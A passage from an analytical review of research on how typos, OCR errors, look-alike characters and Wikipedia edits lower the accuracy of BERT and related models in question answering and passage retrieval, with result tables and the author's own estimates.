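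### One typo in a SQuAD question

For question answering, Sun and colleagues put one typo into each SQuAD 1.1 question and left the passage unchanged:

| Word with the typo | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.4 | 88.2 |
| Largest gradient | 23.6 | 45.9 |
| Random | 35.6 | 60.5 |
| Smallest gradient | 41.8 | 67.6 |

The three conditions rank in the same order as for film reviews, so the gradient norm also helps find the important words in a question. But the losses are far larger. Even a typo in the word with the smallest gradient lowered exact match by 38.6 points, compared with a 1.2-point drop in accuracy on the reviews. Sun and colleagues conclude that question answering with BERT is "much more brittle" than sentiment classification. Supporting that claim would require a fairer comparison of the two tasks than these raw losses.

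They do not define what counts as a changed prediction in question answering. A sentiment classifier has two labels, so any change to a correct prediction makes it wrong. But a question answering model chooses among thousands of spans, many of which differ by a single word. If any new span counts as a change, even a harmless shift from "7 million" to "about 7 million" ends the search.

The scores suggest that this happened often. In the smallest-gradient condition, exact match fell by 38.6 points but F1 by only 20.6. If F1 stayed the same on the questions BERT had already got wrong, the questions that lost their exact match still had an average F1 of 1 − 20.6/38.6, or 0.47. The same calculation gives 0.38 for random words and 0.26 for the largest-gradient words. Many of the new answers must therefore have shared words with the correct one, especially when the typo was in an unimportant word.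 But an answer can share words with the correct one and still be unacceptable, and the same averages could come from near misses or from a mixture of perfect and useless answers.

The missing definition could also make the damage look smaller than it was. If the search stops at the first typo that changes the span, the answer may shift only slightly, even when the next typo would have made BERT answer from the wrong sentence. In that case, 45.9 is not the lowest F1 that a single typo in that word could produce. SQuAD also has several reference answers per question, so the search can end on a typo whose new span matches another reference and does not lower the score. Sun and colleagues do not specify how they scored the damage from typos that left the span unchanged, but this makes no difference with only one typo per question.

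Some typos may have changed the meaning of the question. If a question asks about a treaty of 1937, hitting the key next to the 7 can change the year to 1938, and a different answer may then be reasonable. Ebrahimi and colleagues accepted a changed word only if it was not in the vocabulary, to reduce the risk of altering the meaning. Sun and colleagues mention no such rule and no exception for numbers.

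They stopped at one typo because the loss was already so large. SQuAD therefore has no curve like the one for film reviews, and it is unknown whether the gradient search would also have stalled after a few rounds. They also did not break the SQuAD results down by kind of typo. They report the variation over five runs for the random words in film reviews (0.8 points with one typo), but not for SQuAD.

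Even the 35.6 in the random row comes from a search over the typos in a word, and typos placed without a search lower BERT's score far less. Still, Sun and colleagues present their typos as closer to what users type than earlier adversarial examples were.

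## Ordinary typos in the question

Other experiments used typos generated by a program or made by people while typing, and nobody selected these typos for their effect. BERT loses accuracy in all of these experiments, but much less than when a search picks typos that cause wrong answers.

### Two swapped letters

Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList in *Beyond Accuracy*. It is a collection of simple tests for language models, based on software testing. One type of test changes the input in a way that should not affect the output, then counts how often the output changes. For question answering, they swapped two adjacent characters in SQuAD questions and gave the questions to a BERT-large reader whose F1 on clean questions was 93.2. The answer changed for 11.6% of the questions.

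In one example, the passage says that Newcomen's steam engines "had a duty of about 7 million, but most were closer to 5 million", where duty is an old measure of an engine's efficiency. Asked for the ideal duty of a Newcomen engine, BERT correctly answered "7 million". When "duty" was misspelled as "udty" in the question, it answered "5 million". The word "duty" appears next to "7 million" in the passage, so the typo may have removed a reason to choose that figure.

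Exact match probably fell by less than 11.6 points, since BERT may have replaced some wrong answers with other wrong answers or even with the right ones. However, Ribeiro and colleagues state that in all tests of this type they counted a changed prediction only if its probability also moved by more than 0.1. If they followed this rule on SQuAD too, the true share of changed answers is somewhat higher than 11.6%.

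### Typos from a program and from people

NoiseQA's two sets of keyboard errors allow a more direct comparison, because the program corrupted the same XQuAD questions that people retyped, and the passages stayed clean in both. Ravichander and colleagues report these results for BERT:

| Questions | Word error rate | Character error rate | EM | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 72.8 | 84.7 |
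| Retyped by people | 7.4% | 1.8% | 69.2 | 81.8 |
| Corrupted by the program | 23.9% | 4.1% | 61.8 | 73.6 |

With questions of this length, the program's error rate amounts to about two and a half misspelt words per question, which lowered exact match by 11.0 points. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, a single typo per question lowered it by 38.6 points even when the typo was in the word with the smallest gradient, because their program could choose among many typos.

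Human errors lowered F1 by 2.8 points and program-generated errors lowered it by 11.0, mainly because people made fewer errors. F1 fell by about 0.4 points for each percentage point of word error rate in the retyped questions and by about 0.5 in the corrupted ones. This small gap doesn't necessarily mean that human errors are milder, because several typos in one question can break all its links to the right sentence at once.

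The average for the retyped questions includes many questions without any error. Only 51.6% differed from the original, and BERT gives the same answer to an identical question, so the whole loss comes from the questions that changed. On those, BERT's scores fell by an average of 7.0 points of exact match and 5.5 of F1. This is probably the best available estimate of how much BERT's scores fall when someone makes a slip or two in a SQuAD question and does not correct it.

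The program's typos lowered F1 by as much as exact match, whereas the searched typos of Sun and colleagues lowered exact match by 44.8 points but F1 by only 27.7 when the word to misspell was chosen at random. Some of the F1 loss from ordinary typos must come from answers that were only partly right to begin with, but the averages suggest that these typos, when they do harm, often make BERT choose an answer from a different part of the passage. The averages also fit the suspicion that Sun and colleagues' search often stopped at a typo that changed the answer span harmlessly.

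Ravichander and colleagues' text gives the losses as 11.1 and 2.4 points of F1, which match the averages over the four readers they tested. Another of the four, RoBERTa, is a version of BERT with more thorough pre-training. It scored almost the same as BERT on clean questions, with an F1 of 84.4, but lost only 7.5 points to the program's typos and 1.1 to people's, so a reader's clean score is a poor guide to how much typos will lower its score.

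### Which words and which errors

Ravichander and colleagues also had the program put typos in only certain kinds of words. Typos in all the function words, which they define as conjunctions, pronouns and articles, lowered BERT's F1 by 6.7 points. Typos in all the content words, which they define as nouns and adjectives, lowered it by 11.7 points. Content words were expected to matter more, since nouns and adjectives usually identify the relevant sentence. The loss from function words is surprisingly large, but the program may have counted "who" and "what" as pronouns, as grammarians often do, and so corrupted the words that indicate whether the answer is a person or a thing.

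Oddly, corrupting every noun and adjective did hardly more harm than corrupting a quarter of all words at random. This may be because the random typos also hit verbs, numbers and question words such as "when" and "where", which may belong to neither group. F1 was still about 73 when all the nouns and adjectives contained errors, so BERT must be able to answer many questions from the remaining words or from the damaged ones.

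For a third test, they used 1,742 of the 4,518 pairs of words and misspellings in their Wikipedia list, keeping only misspellings that a slip on the keyboard could explain and that did not sound like the correct word. With these errors, BERT scored an F1 of 78.6 on 2,716 questions containing at least one commonly misspelt word. They report a drop of 6.1 points, which is the difference from the clean score on XQuAD, but XQuAD has only 1,190 questions. If the 2,716 come from the full SQuAD development set, on which BERT scored 88.8, the drop could be nearer 10 points.

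None of these sets has quite the mixture of errors that people make when they ask their own questions. Ravichander and colleagues looked for errors in 150 questions from Yahoo! Answers, a website where people put questions to other users, and ignored deliberate spellings such as "thanx". They list 124 errors:

| Error | Example | Total | Clearly a typing slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apostrophe | it's → its | 55 | 0 |
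| Space | a lot → alot | 18 | 4 |
| Deletion | school → schol | 18 | 10 |
| Substitution | warranty → warrenty | 12 | 2 |
| Swap | type → tpye | 11 | 9 |
| Insertion | answer → asnswer | 9 | 5 |
| Neighbouring key | of → if | 1 | 1 |

Three quarters of the errors in the sample could have come from not knowing the correct form. The retyped NoiseQA questions contain too few errors of this sort. The program's main set contains only slips onto a neighbouring key, which occur once in the sample. The sample is small, and software may have corrected some slips before the questions appeared online. Still, the program's set is best understood as a stress test at a known error rate, and its 11-point loss does not predict the loss for real users.

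### Three people typing the same question

NoiseQA has only one retyped version of each question, so it cannot show how much the results depend on who does the typing. For *READIN*, Si, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had three people type each question, in Chinese. One of their datasets uses 3,219 questions from CMRC2018, where each answer is a span of a given passage, as in SQuAD. They left the passages unchanged.

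Most people type Chinese by spelling the pronunciation in Latin letters, called pinyin, and then choosing the intended word from a list the software suggests. The three typists used different software because these lists differ between programs. They had to type at least about 40 characters a minute and could not correct anything. In a sample of the errors across READIN's tasks, 56% came from choosing the wrong word from the list and 44% from mistyping the pinyin.

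Such errors usually produce a real word. In a question about the Second Baptist Church in Detroit, one typist entered "re" instead of "er", and "second" became "geothermal". Chinese versions of BERT normally treat each character as a separate token, so the model receives familiar tokens with the wrong meaning rather than the strange fragments that a typo produces in English.

Si and colleagues report two scores for the typed questions. The average score is the mean over all three versions. For the worst-case score, they take the lowest of the three results for each question, so that a question counts as correct only if the model answers all three versions correctly. The table gives exact match for two Chinese relatives of BERT:

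| Reader | Clean | Average of three | Worst of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-wwm | 69.8 | 60.8 | 46.7 |
| MacBERT | 67.7 | 56.7 | 41.3 |

The average losses of 9 and 11 points are larger than the 3.6 points BERT lost on the retyped English questions, partly because the Chinese typists made many more errors, getting 17.4% of the characters wrong. This percentage is not directly comparable with the 1.8% in NoiseQA, because a Chinese character carries more information than a letter, but the speed requirement and the ban on corrections must have raised the Chinese rate. The typed errors seem realistic. Si and colleagues showed two judges pairs of sentences, one with typed errors and one with errors generated by a program, and the judges considered the typed version more plausible 87.5% of the time.

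The worst-case scores are about 14 and 15 points below the averages, although none of the typists was trying to mislead a model. Si and colleagues only selected the most harmful of three versions afterward. A program that tries dozens of typos on BERT also selects the most harmful, but from more candidates.

### Why a search does so much more damage

CheckList provides a measured rate for the earlier calculation, which assumed that each typo had a 5% chance of changing the prediction. With an 11.6% chance and independent typos, the share of answers that at least one of n typos changes is

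1 − (1 − 0.116)ⁿ = 1 − 0.884ⁿ

which gives these values:

| Typos tried (n) | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% |
| 3 | 30.9% |
| 6 | 52.3% |
| 7 | 57.8% |
| 10 | 70.9% |
| 20 | 91.5% |

In Sun and colleagues' experiment, BERT lost 56% of its correct answers when the typo was in a random word and 71% when it was in the word with the largest gradient. According to the formula, a 56% loss would take six or seven attempts, and a 71% loss about ten.

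The retyped NoiseQA questions give a similar result, with the advantage that they measure lost exact matches instead of changed answers. BERT lost about 7 points on the questions with an error, or nearly 10% of its correct answers if these questions were as easy as the rest. At that rate, a loss of 56% would take about eight attempts.

These numbers are only an illustration. The CheckList test used BERT-large and swaps, while Sun and colleagues used BERT-base and six kinds of error, and a changed answer is not the same as a lost exact match. More importantly, typos in the same word are not independent. If BERT can answer a question without the word "the", no misspelling of "the" is likely to matter. In an extreme case, half of the questions might be immune and the other half might have a 23.2% chance of changing with each typo. A single typo would still change 11.6% of the answers on average,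 but six attempts would change only 40%, and no number of attempts could change more than 50%.

Most words have far more than seven possible typos. If the program tried 40 independent typos per word, the formula predicts over 99% of the answers would change. The actual loss was much smaller, so either the program tried few typos or, more probably, many of them had similar effects.

READIN partly tests the assumption of independence. RoBERTa-wwm kept 87% of its clean exact-match score on an average typed version. If the three typed versions acted independently on questions of equal difficulty, it should keep 0.87³, or about 66%, in the worst case, which gives an exact match of about 46. The measured value is 46.7. For MacBERT, the prediction is about 40 and the measured value is 41.3. The predictions are close, perhaps because three people using different software often make errors in different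 words. They would probably be less accurate for a search confined to one word.

The results on ordinary typos and on typos found by search are therefore compatible. A single ordinary typo leaves most of BERT's answers unchanged, but for many questions there is some typo that would change the answer.

### When the system has to find the passage first

SQuAD gives the reader model the right passage. A search engine or a system that answers questions from all of Wikipedia must first find that passage, and a typo in the question can make the search fail. An extractive reader model then cannot give the right answer, because the answer is not in the text it receives.

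Many such systems use a dense retriever, in which BERT turns every passage into a single vector in advance and turns the question into another vector when a user asks it. The system then returns the passages whose vectors are most similar to the question's. Because the retriever encodes the question and the passage separately, it cannot compare their words as a reader does. A typo that shifts the question's vector changes its similarity to millions of passages.

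Zhuang and Zuccon (2021) measured the effect of typos on MS MARCO, a collection of real Bing search queries and 8.8 million passages, in *Dealing with Typos for BERT-based Passage Retrieval and Ranking*. They put one random typo into each of 6,980 test queries, avoiding very short words. The queries average about six words, so a single typo affects a larger share of a query than of a SQuAD question.

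They compared three systems. The first, BM25, is a traditional method that looks for exact word matches. The second was a dense retriever. The third, a re-ranker, took the dense retriever's 1,000 best passages and had BERT read each one together with the query, much as a reader does. The main measure, MRR@10, is an average over all queries. A query scores 1 if the first relevant passage is ranked first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third and so on, and 0 if it is not in the top ten.

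| System | MRR@10, clean | MRR@10, one typo | Recall in top 1,000, clean | Recall in top 1,000, one typo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.187 | 0.120 | 85.7% | 69.6% |
| Dense retriever | 0.296 | 0.141 | 94.0% | 71.2% |
| Re-ranker | 0.379 | 0.250 | 94.0% | 71.2% |

With typos in the queries, the dense retriever lost more than half of its MRR@10 and most of its lead over BM25. Recall, the percentage of relevant passages that the system finds, also fell. Most queries have only one relevant passage, and it was missing from the first 1,000 results for about 29% of queries with a typo, compared with 6% without one. The kind of typo made little difference, although deletions harmed the dense retriever slightly less than other kinds did. The largest losses often came from typos in words essential to the query. For about 300 queries the typo improved the ranking, generally because it was in an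 unimportant word.

The re-ranker's score fell by 34%, and we can use the table to estimate how much of this was due to the retriever. If each query has one relevant passage, dividing MRR@10 by recall gives the average score on queries whose passage was among the 1,000 candidates. This average fell by 13%, from 0.40 to 0.35, while recall fell by 24%. Most of the loss therefore occurred during retrieval, before BERT read the query and the passage together. The estimate may understate the re-ranker's own weakness, because the queries whose passage the retriever still found were probably easier.

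MS MARCO itself contains a few typos that real users made. One person typed "sydeny climate", and the dense retriever did not return the relevant passage among its first 1,000 results.

The losses are also large for questions with short factual answers. Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas (2022), in *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings*, used Natural Questions, a set of questions from Google's search logs that Wikipedia can answer. They gave each word a 20% chance of a typo and checked whether any of the retrieved passages contained the answer:

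| Typos | Top 5 | Top 20 | Top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | 78.2% | 85.4% |
| In random words | 49.5% | 64.0% | 76.1% |
| In words other than stopwords | 40.6% | 55.5% | 68.7% |
| In phrases shared with the passage | 38.9% | 53.4% | 68.0% |

Stopwords are very common words such as "the". The shared phrases are mostly names, such as "president of the united states". These percentages are an upper limit on the accuracy of any extractive reader that receives the passages. With 20 passages, a perfect reader could answer 78.2% of the clean questions but only 64.0% of those with random typos. Retrieving more passages raises this limit but also gives the reader more text from which to pick a wrong answer.

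BERT's own errors as a reader add to the retriever's. With random typos, the retriever kept 82% of its clean top-20 score. BERT kept 85% of its exact match score on NoiseQA's program-generated typos. If the two losses were independent, a system with both components would keep about 70% of its correct answers. This estimate is rough because it combines results from two datasets, and the figure would be higher if the same questions tended to fail at both stages.

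Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas also found that typos on MS MARCO did more harm in words that were rare in the training questions. This helps explain the results for names, which vary more from one set of questions to another than words like "who" or "was".

Real typos in search queries appear to be at least as harmful as artificial ones. Zhuang and Zuccon (2022), in *CharacterBERT and Self-Teaching for Improving the Robustness of Dense Retrievers*, took 60 misspelt queries from AOL's search logs, along with corrected versions, and had the retrieved passages rated for relevance. They scored the results with nDCG@10, which ranges from 0 to 1 and is highest when the most relevant passages come first. A BERT-based dense retriever scored 0.722 on the corrected queries and 0.283 on the queries as typed, a drop of 61%. On two other sets of queries, adding one artificial typo to each query lowered the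 same retriever's score by about 50%.

All 60 queries contain a typo, so they measure how much a typo lowers the score, not how much typos harm a search engine overall. Almost half of the retyped NoiseQA questions contain no typo, which may explain why this result seems to contradict NoiseQA, where people's errors did much less harm than the program's. A commercial spelling corrector brought the score back to 0.716, so nearly all of the loss was avoidable.

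The same paper traces the loss to how WordPiece splits misspelt words. One typo usually changed two or three tokens in an MS MARCO query, which has about seven on average. The more tokens it changed, the less similar the misspelt query's vector was to the original's, and the further the ranking fell. This is more direct evidence for the role of WordPiece than Sun and colleagues had, although a typo that changes many tokens may also be in a longer and more informative word.

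Typos still affect newer systems that combine retrieval with a large language model. *How You Ask Matters!* (2026) tested systems that decide when to look something up. Spelling errors lowered the accuracy of the language model QwQ from 63.4% to 50.6% on 2WIKI, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The model also read the misspelt questions itself, so retrieval may account for only part of the loss. Retrievers have improved since BERT, but they still have weaknesses. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) found that retrievers built on large language models withstand misspellings better than BERT-style ones but are still vulnerable to synonym substitutions in the query.

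## When the passage is corrupted

A typo in the passage, like one in the question, can prevent a model from matching the two. It can also damage the answer, because an extractive model copies its answer from the passage. Researchers who test models on noisy passages therefore have to decide how to score a misspelt answer, and their different choices partly explain why published results differ.

### Scoring a misspelt answer

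Suppose noise turns "The library opened in 1923" into "The lirbary oepned in 1932", and BERT answers "1932". It has found the right place in the passage, but the reference answer is "1923", so it scores 0 on both exact match and F1. An experimenter can prevent this by changing the reference to "1932", adding noise only outside the answer, or discarding every question whose answer has changed.

Keeping the original reference puts a ceiling on the score. If each word has a probability w of containing an error, independently of the others, an answer of n words stays intact with probability

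(1 − w)ⁿ

At an error rate of 5%, about 86% of three-word answers stay intact, and at 25% only 42% do. Even a reader that always selected the right span could not exceed these exact-match rates on these answers.

With rewritten references, the same reader would score 100%, because the score now measures only whether it finds the answer, not whether the answer is useful. Someone who wants to know when the library opened would still get the wrong year. Rewriting also suits only readers that copy answers from the passage. A model that writes its own answers would lose the point if it corrected a misspelling.

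Leaving the answer free of typos avoids these problems but makes the answer easier to find. An intact date or name is still recognizable in a garbled passage, and a model trained on such passages could learn to pick the only span without typos.

### An error in every word

The heaviest noise comes from Aspillaga, Carvallo and Araujo (2020), who in *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* set out to alter every word of the passages in SQuAD 1.1's development set. They left the questions clean and rewrote the references to match the noisy passages. The five kinds of noise follow Belinkov and Bisk's translation experiment. BERT-large scored as follows:

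| Noise in the passage | Example | EM | Share of clean EM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | expression | 82.5 | 100% |
| Human misspellings | receive → recieve | 47.7 | 58% |
| Two adjacent letters swapped | exrpession | 33.8 | 41% |
| Inner letters shuffled | esroxiespn | 28.6 | 35% |
| One letter replaced by a neighbouring key | exprwssion | 23.1 | 28% |
| All letters shuffled | rsnixpoees | 5.5 | 7% |

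One example, with the inner letters of words shuffled, comes from an article on Genghis Khan. The question asks who "was delegated command of the Mongol forces against the Jin dynasty", and the passage mentions a man who "was given cmmnoad of the Monogl focres angisat the Jin dytasny". Of the important words in the question, only "Jin" still has an exact match. The man was the general Muqali, but the passage now spells his name "Maluqi", so that spelling counts as the correct answer. BERT still answered more than a quarter of the questions correctly when passages were shuffled this way.

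The human misspellings were taken from website edit histories and inserted into the passages, so they are not strictly natural noise. A word changed only if the collection contained a misspelling of it, and Aspillaga and colleagues do not report how many words changed. BERT's higher score may partly reflect words that stayed correct. The researchers instead suggest that BERT had seen common misspellings in its training text, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

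Replacing one letter unexpectedly did more harm than swapping two, and the paper offers two possible reasons. WordPiece may split a word with swapped letters into pieces whose vectors are closer to those of the original. Or people may swap letters more often than they hit a neighbouring key, so BERT would have seen more swaps during training. The paper tests neither explanation.

Neither idea fits the results for shuffled words very well. BERT scored 5.5 points higher when all the inner letters were shuffled than when a single letter was wrong. Yet "esroxiespn" hardly seems closer to "expression" than "exprwssion" does, and people seldom scramble words like that when they write.

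A simpler explanation may be that the keyboard errors affected more words. Shuffling inner letters cannot change words of three letters or fewer, such as "Jin", "of" and "the". Belinkov and Bisk also swapped letters only in words of four letters or more, and Aspillaga and colleagues may have kept that rule. A keyboard error can occur in any word and can replace the first letter, where WordPiece starts its search.

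The results for Match-LSTM, an older recurrent network, support this explanation. Match-LSTM looks up whole words, so it cannot benefit from a lucky split into pieces. Keyboard errors still lowered its exact match more than the other milder kinds of noise did, to 9.4, compared with 17.8 for swaps and 20.2 for shuffled inner letters. A proper test would apply all three kinds of noise to the inner letters of the same words.

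An average SQuAD passage with an error in every word contains more than a hundred errors. Aspillaga and colleagues warn that some of their noise is far more aggressive than one would expect in practice, and they regard BERT's score with human misspellings as a lower bound on how well it would handle misspellings in real use.

### Letters that only look the same

In *Evaluating Neural Model Robustness for Machine Comprehension*, Winston Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2021) replaced 25% of the characters in the passage with Unicode characters that look identical, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a", but left the answers unchanged. Two people who examined 100 altered passages could not tell them from the originals. But WordPiece treats the two letters as different characters, so it breaks up the word or replaces it with the unknown token.

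On SQuAD, this change, which people could not see, raised the number of questions that BERT-large answered wrongly from 1,732 to 4,028. If this covers all 10,570 development questions, the share of correct answers fell from 83.6% to 61.9%. Winston Wu and colleagues also replaced a quarter of the words with their nearest neighbours in a set of word vectors, for example "microscopic" with "insects". This led to only 2,981 errors, even though the passage kept its meaning in just 65% of the cases they checked.

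BERT kept 74% of its correct answers in this experiment, compared with 28% under the keyboard errors of Aspillaga and colleagues. Both experiments altered roughly one letter per word on average, and the clean answers probably explain part of the difference. Winston Wu and colleagues found that questions beginning with "when" or "how", which usually ask for a date or a number, were among the easiest for BERT under every kind of noise. If the passage contains only one intact date, BERT may not need to understand much of the surrounding text. But the experiments also differed in that random replacement leaves some words untouched, including about a quarter of those with five letters, and the two groups used different versions of BERT-large.

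A question-answering model built on ELMo, an older language model that computes its word vectors from letters, did worse. Its errors rose from 3,732 to 7,879, so it kept about 39% of its correct answers. Computing vectors from letters evidently does not help much if the model has never learned what the substitute letters stand for.

Winston Wu and colleagues repeated the test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions that people wrote before anyone looked for passages containing the answers. BERT's errors rose 25%, from 6,089 to 7,608, compared with a 133% rise on SQuAD. The rise might be smaller because TriviaQA questions do not borrow their wording from the passage, so there are fewer matches for typos to break. But BERT also made many more errors on the clean TriviaQA passages, so it may have had fewer correct answers to lose. Wu and colleagues do not report how many TriviaQA questions they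 used, so the share BERT lost is unknown.

### Errors at the rate people make them

Unlike spammers, ordinary writers do not use look-alike characters, and nobody misspells every word. To find more realistic error rates, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, analysed collections of writing in which annotators had corrected the mistakes. Native English-speaking students made errors in 4.7% of words and punctuation marks, and English learners in 6.6% to 11.7%. In Czech, the rate was 5.8% for native schoolchildren, 15.6% for web discussions and 22.1% for learners. At the native English students' rate, an average SQuAD passage would contain about seven errors.

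Their program imitates each group's errors in spelling, capitals, accents, word endings, punctuation, spacing, word order and common phrases. They used it to test BERT-base on SQuAD 2.0 and a Czech translation of it. Inside the answers, they allowed only errors that keep the word count the same, so that the program could still locate the answer. They allowed any of the errors elsewhere.

Náplava and colleagues single out punctuation errors in reading comprehension. They added the types of error cumulatively, and F1 fell for every group of Czech writers when they added punctuation errors. SQuAD's scoring ignores punctuation, so these errors must have led BERT to select different words. Perhaps BERT uses commas and full stops to identify where a phrase ends. Most experiments on typos don't alter punctuation, so they miss this effect.

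They also conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the kind. Performance fell roughly linearly as the share of altered words rose to 30%, at similar rates for groups that make different errors. However, these results come from grammatical analysis, name recognition and machine translation, and it is less certain that question answering follows the same pattern. The kind of noise clearly mattered in the experiment by Aspillaga and colleagues, where BERT kept between 7% and 58% of its score, but that experiment included shuffling all the letters of a word, which is not an error that people make.

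### What Wikipedia's editors change

For the main tests in *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Yulong Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) used Wikipedia edits rather than artificial noise. They searched the revision histories of the articles in SQuAD's development set for edits to the passages SQuAD uses, then gave models the edited version in place of the original. If a passage had several edited versions, they picked one at random. They left the questions and reference answers unchanged, and kept only questions whose reference answers all still occurred in the edited text.

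The 16 readers tested were BERT and its close relatives, all encoder-only models, which turn text into vectors but do not generate text. F1 fell by 0.2% to 1.0% of its original value on SQuAD 1.1, and by 0.4% to 1.5% overall on SQuAD 2.0. The largest drop for any group of questions was 3.06%, for a version of ALBERT on the answerable questions in SQuAD 2.0.

The overall figures for SQuAD 2.0 understate the loss on answerable questions. The four versions of BERT lost 1.6% to 2.5% on these questions, but three of them improved slightly on unanswerable ones. The edits may have made BERT abstain more often, which would produce this pattern.

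These small losses are consistent with the large ones in the other experiments because most of the edits were not typos. When Yulong Wu and colleagues classified a sample of the edits, the most common types were copy editing, which includes rephrasing and corrections to grammar and spelling, and the addition of new material, so many edits must have improved the text. The study also excludes any question whose answer an editor had misspelt. It shows that BERT performs well after ordinary edits to an encyclopedia, but provides little evidence about passages with many typos.

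Yulong Wu and colleagues compared 384 cases in which an edit to the passage made at least one model answer incorrectly with 384 in which every model still answered correctly. Among the answerable questions, the sentence containing the answer was unchanged in 34.5% of the failures and 71.5% of the successes. The kind and size of the edit made little difference. If typos behave the same way, a random typo in a passage of several sentences will usually do little harm, because it will usually fall outside the sentence containing the answer.

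They also tested larger models that generate their answers. Flan-T5, which comes in several sizes, lost between 0.6% and 1.4% on the full sets of edited passages. For chat models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, they counted an answer as correct if it contained a reference answer. Most of these models' scores changed by about 1% or less, and some improved slightly. Falcon-7B was the exception, losing 5.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

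The losses were much larger on two "challenge" sets that contain only questions on which encoder-only models had failed. GPT-4o fell from 93.2% to 85.9% on the set from SQuAD 1.1 and from 80.1% to 75.1% on the set from SQuAD 2.0. Gemma-7B lost 16.7% of its score on the SQuAD 1.1 set, and Falcon-7B lost 28.3% on the SQuAD 2.0 set. Yulong Wu and colleagues conclude that the larger models inherit the errors of the smaller ones.

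These sets make the losses look worse than they would be in normal use. For each pair of passage versions, the program that built the sets tried both as the "original" and chose the order that produced more failures. A drop on these questions is therefore close to the worst case, like the result of a search for adversarial typos, although the search targeted other models. Some of the edits may also have made the question unanswerable. In a similar sample of 210 failures, people could still find the correct answer in 86% of cases, so the edit rather than the model may explain the other 14%.

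Edits did more harm on other benchmarks, even without this selection. Thirteen language models lost an average of 4.7% on HotpotQA, which requires facts from several paragraphs, and 11% to 13% on three sets of questions that people wrote to defeat particular models. On DROP, which asks for counting and arithmetic, the average loss was 22.2%. Yulong Wu and colleagues take this to mean that the edits impair numerical reasoning. But if an editor updates a population figure, the correct result of any calculation that uses it changes, while the reference answer stays the same. Some answers marked wrong on DROP may therefore be right for the edited passage.

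### Scanned documents

Wikipedia's editors correct typos, but nobody has proofread most of the old newspapers and books that libraries have scanned. Optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text, often misreads faded ink and unusual type, so heavy noise is normal in passages from these scans.

*ChroniclingAmericaQA* (2024) is a set of questions about American newspapers from 1800 to 1920. The researchers had GPT-3.5 correct the OCR text, then generated questions and answers from the corrected version. A BERT-base reader trained on SQuAD scored 44.7 EM and 57.2 F1 with the corrected passages, but 27.1 EM and 40.3 F1 with the raw OCR text.

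Damaged answers might explain most of this loss. The answers average two words, and Piryani, Mozafari and colleagues (2025), in *MultiOCR-QA*, report a word error rate of about 26% for a set of English passages that come mostly from the same collection. By the formula above, about 55% of two-word answers would survive intact. BERT kept slightly more, 61% of its exact matches, which is possible because OCR errors tend to cluster in the worst parts of a page. Further training on the newspaper questions raised BERT's clean score to 63.9 EM, but it still kept 62% of its exact matches on the raw text. This stability suggests that damage to the passages limits the score more than the model's quality does. GPT-3.5 may also have inserted wrong words while correcting the text, so some reference answers may never have appeared in the raw passages.

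The results for large language models are harder to interpret. Llama 2 70B included the reference answer in 48.4% of its replies when given corrected passages, but in only 6.4% when given raw ones. OCR errors alone can hardly explain this drop, because BERT lost far less on the same data. Piryani and colleagues took 10,000 of their 10,875 English questions from this collection and found much smaller losses with newer models. The share of replies containing the answer fell from 59.3% to 52.0% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 53.2% to 49.2% for Gemma 2 27B. The newer models may be better, but the gap is so large that the earlier experiment seems likely to have had a problem.

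Gemma 2 thus kept 92% of its score, far more than the 55% of answers calculated from the formula to survive. Either it restored many misread answers, which an extractive reader cannot do, or OCR had damaged fewer answers than the formula implies. Language models do not always correct misread words. In a German example from Piryani and colleagues, OCR had turned "Bürgermeister" (mayor) into "Bürgermeistet", and the model named the right man but copied the misspelt title.

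On the French passages, the share of Gemma 2's replies that contained the answer fell by 20%, from 52.6% to 42.1%. BERTScore, which compares the vectors of the words instead of their spelling, fell by only 1.5%. The smaller drop would make sense if many replies were correct except for a misread letter. But BERTScore also tends to be high for replies that are merely similar to the reference, so the small drop is weak evidence of this. The German results are of little use, because even the supposedly corrected text was full of errors and native speakers rated the questions and answers poorly.

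Modern documents cause similar problems. *DocVQA* (2020) contains questions about scanned forms, reports and letters. The best BERT reader, trained on both SQuAD and these documents, gave exactly the right answer to 55.8% of the test questions, compared with 94.4% for people. The OCR text contained all the words of the answer in the right order for only 77.0% of the questions, which limits what any extractive reader can achieve. Answers can be missing because OCR misread letters or because reading a table or form as one long line separated words that belong together. Some answers, such as the number of illustrations in a leaflet, are not written on the page.

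Exact match gives no credit for a correct answer with one misread letter, so the main measure in *DocVQA* gives partial credit based on how many characters differ. The same BERT reader scored 0.665 out of 1 on this measure.

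## Why question answering loses more than sentiment classification

Sun and colleagues called BERT more brittle on question answering because typos lowered its score by many more points on SQuAD than on film review sentiment. But guessing scores about 50% on sentiment and almost zero on SQuAD, so a fair comparison must correct for lucky guesses as well as use the same typos on both tasks.

### The same noise on five tasks

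Bagla, Kumar and colleagues (2021) came closest to this in a sequel to *Noisy Text Data* with almost the same title. They replaced a fixed percentage of the characters in every text with neighbouring keys, in the training and test data alike, and fine-tuned BERT-base on the result. Besides SST-2 and SQuAD 2.0, they used IMDB, a collection of whole film reviews. STS-B asks how similar two sentences are in meaning, and CoNLL-2003 asks for the names of people, places and organisations in news text. The scores are F1, except on STS-B, where the measure is the correlation with human ratings:

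| Characters replaced | SST-2 | IMDB | SQuAD 2.0 | STS-B | CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 91.8 | 93.8 | 71.8 | 0.896 | 94.5 |
| 5% | 88.0 | 91.4 | 65.0 | 0.779 | 90.0 |
| 10% | 84.7 | 88.2 | 55.2 | 0.624 | 85.0 |
| 15% | 80.4 | 84.3 | 48.2 | 0.490 | 81.2 |
| 20% | 79.0 | 81.0 | 41.7 | 0.398 | 78.4 |
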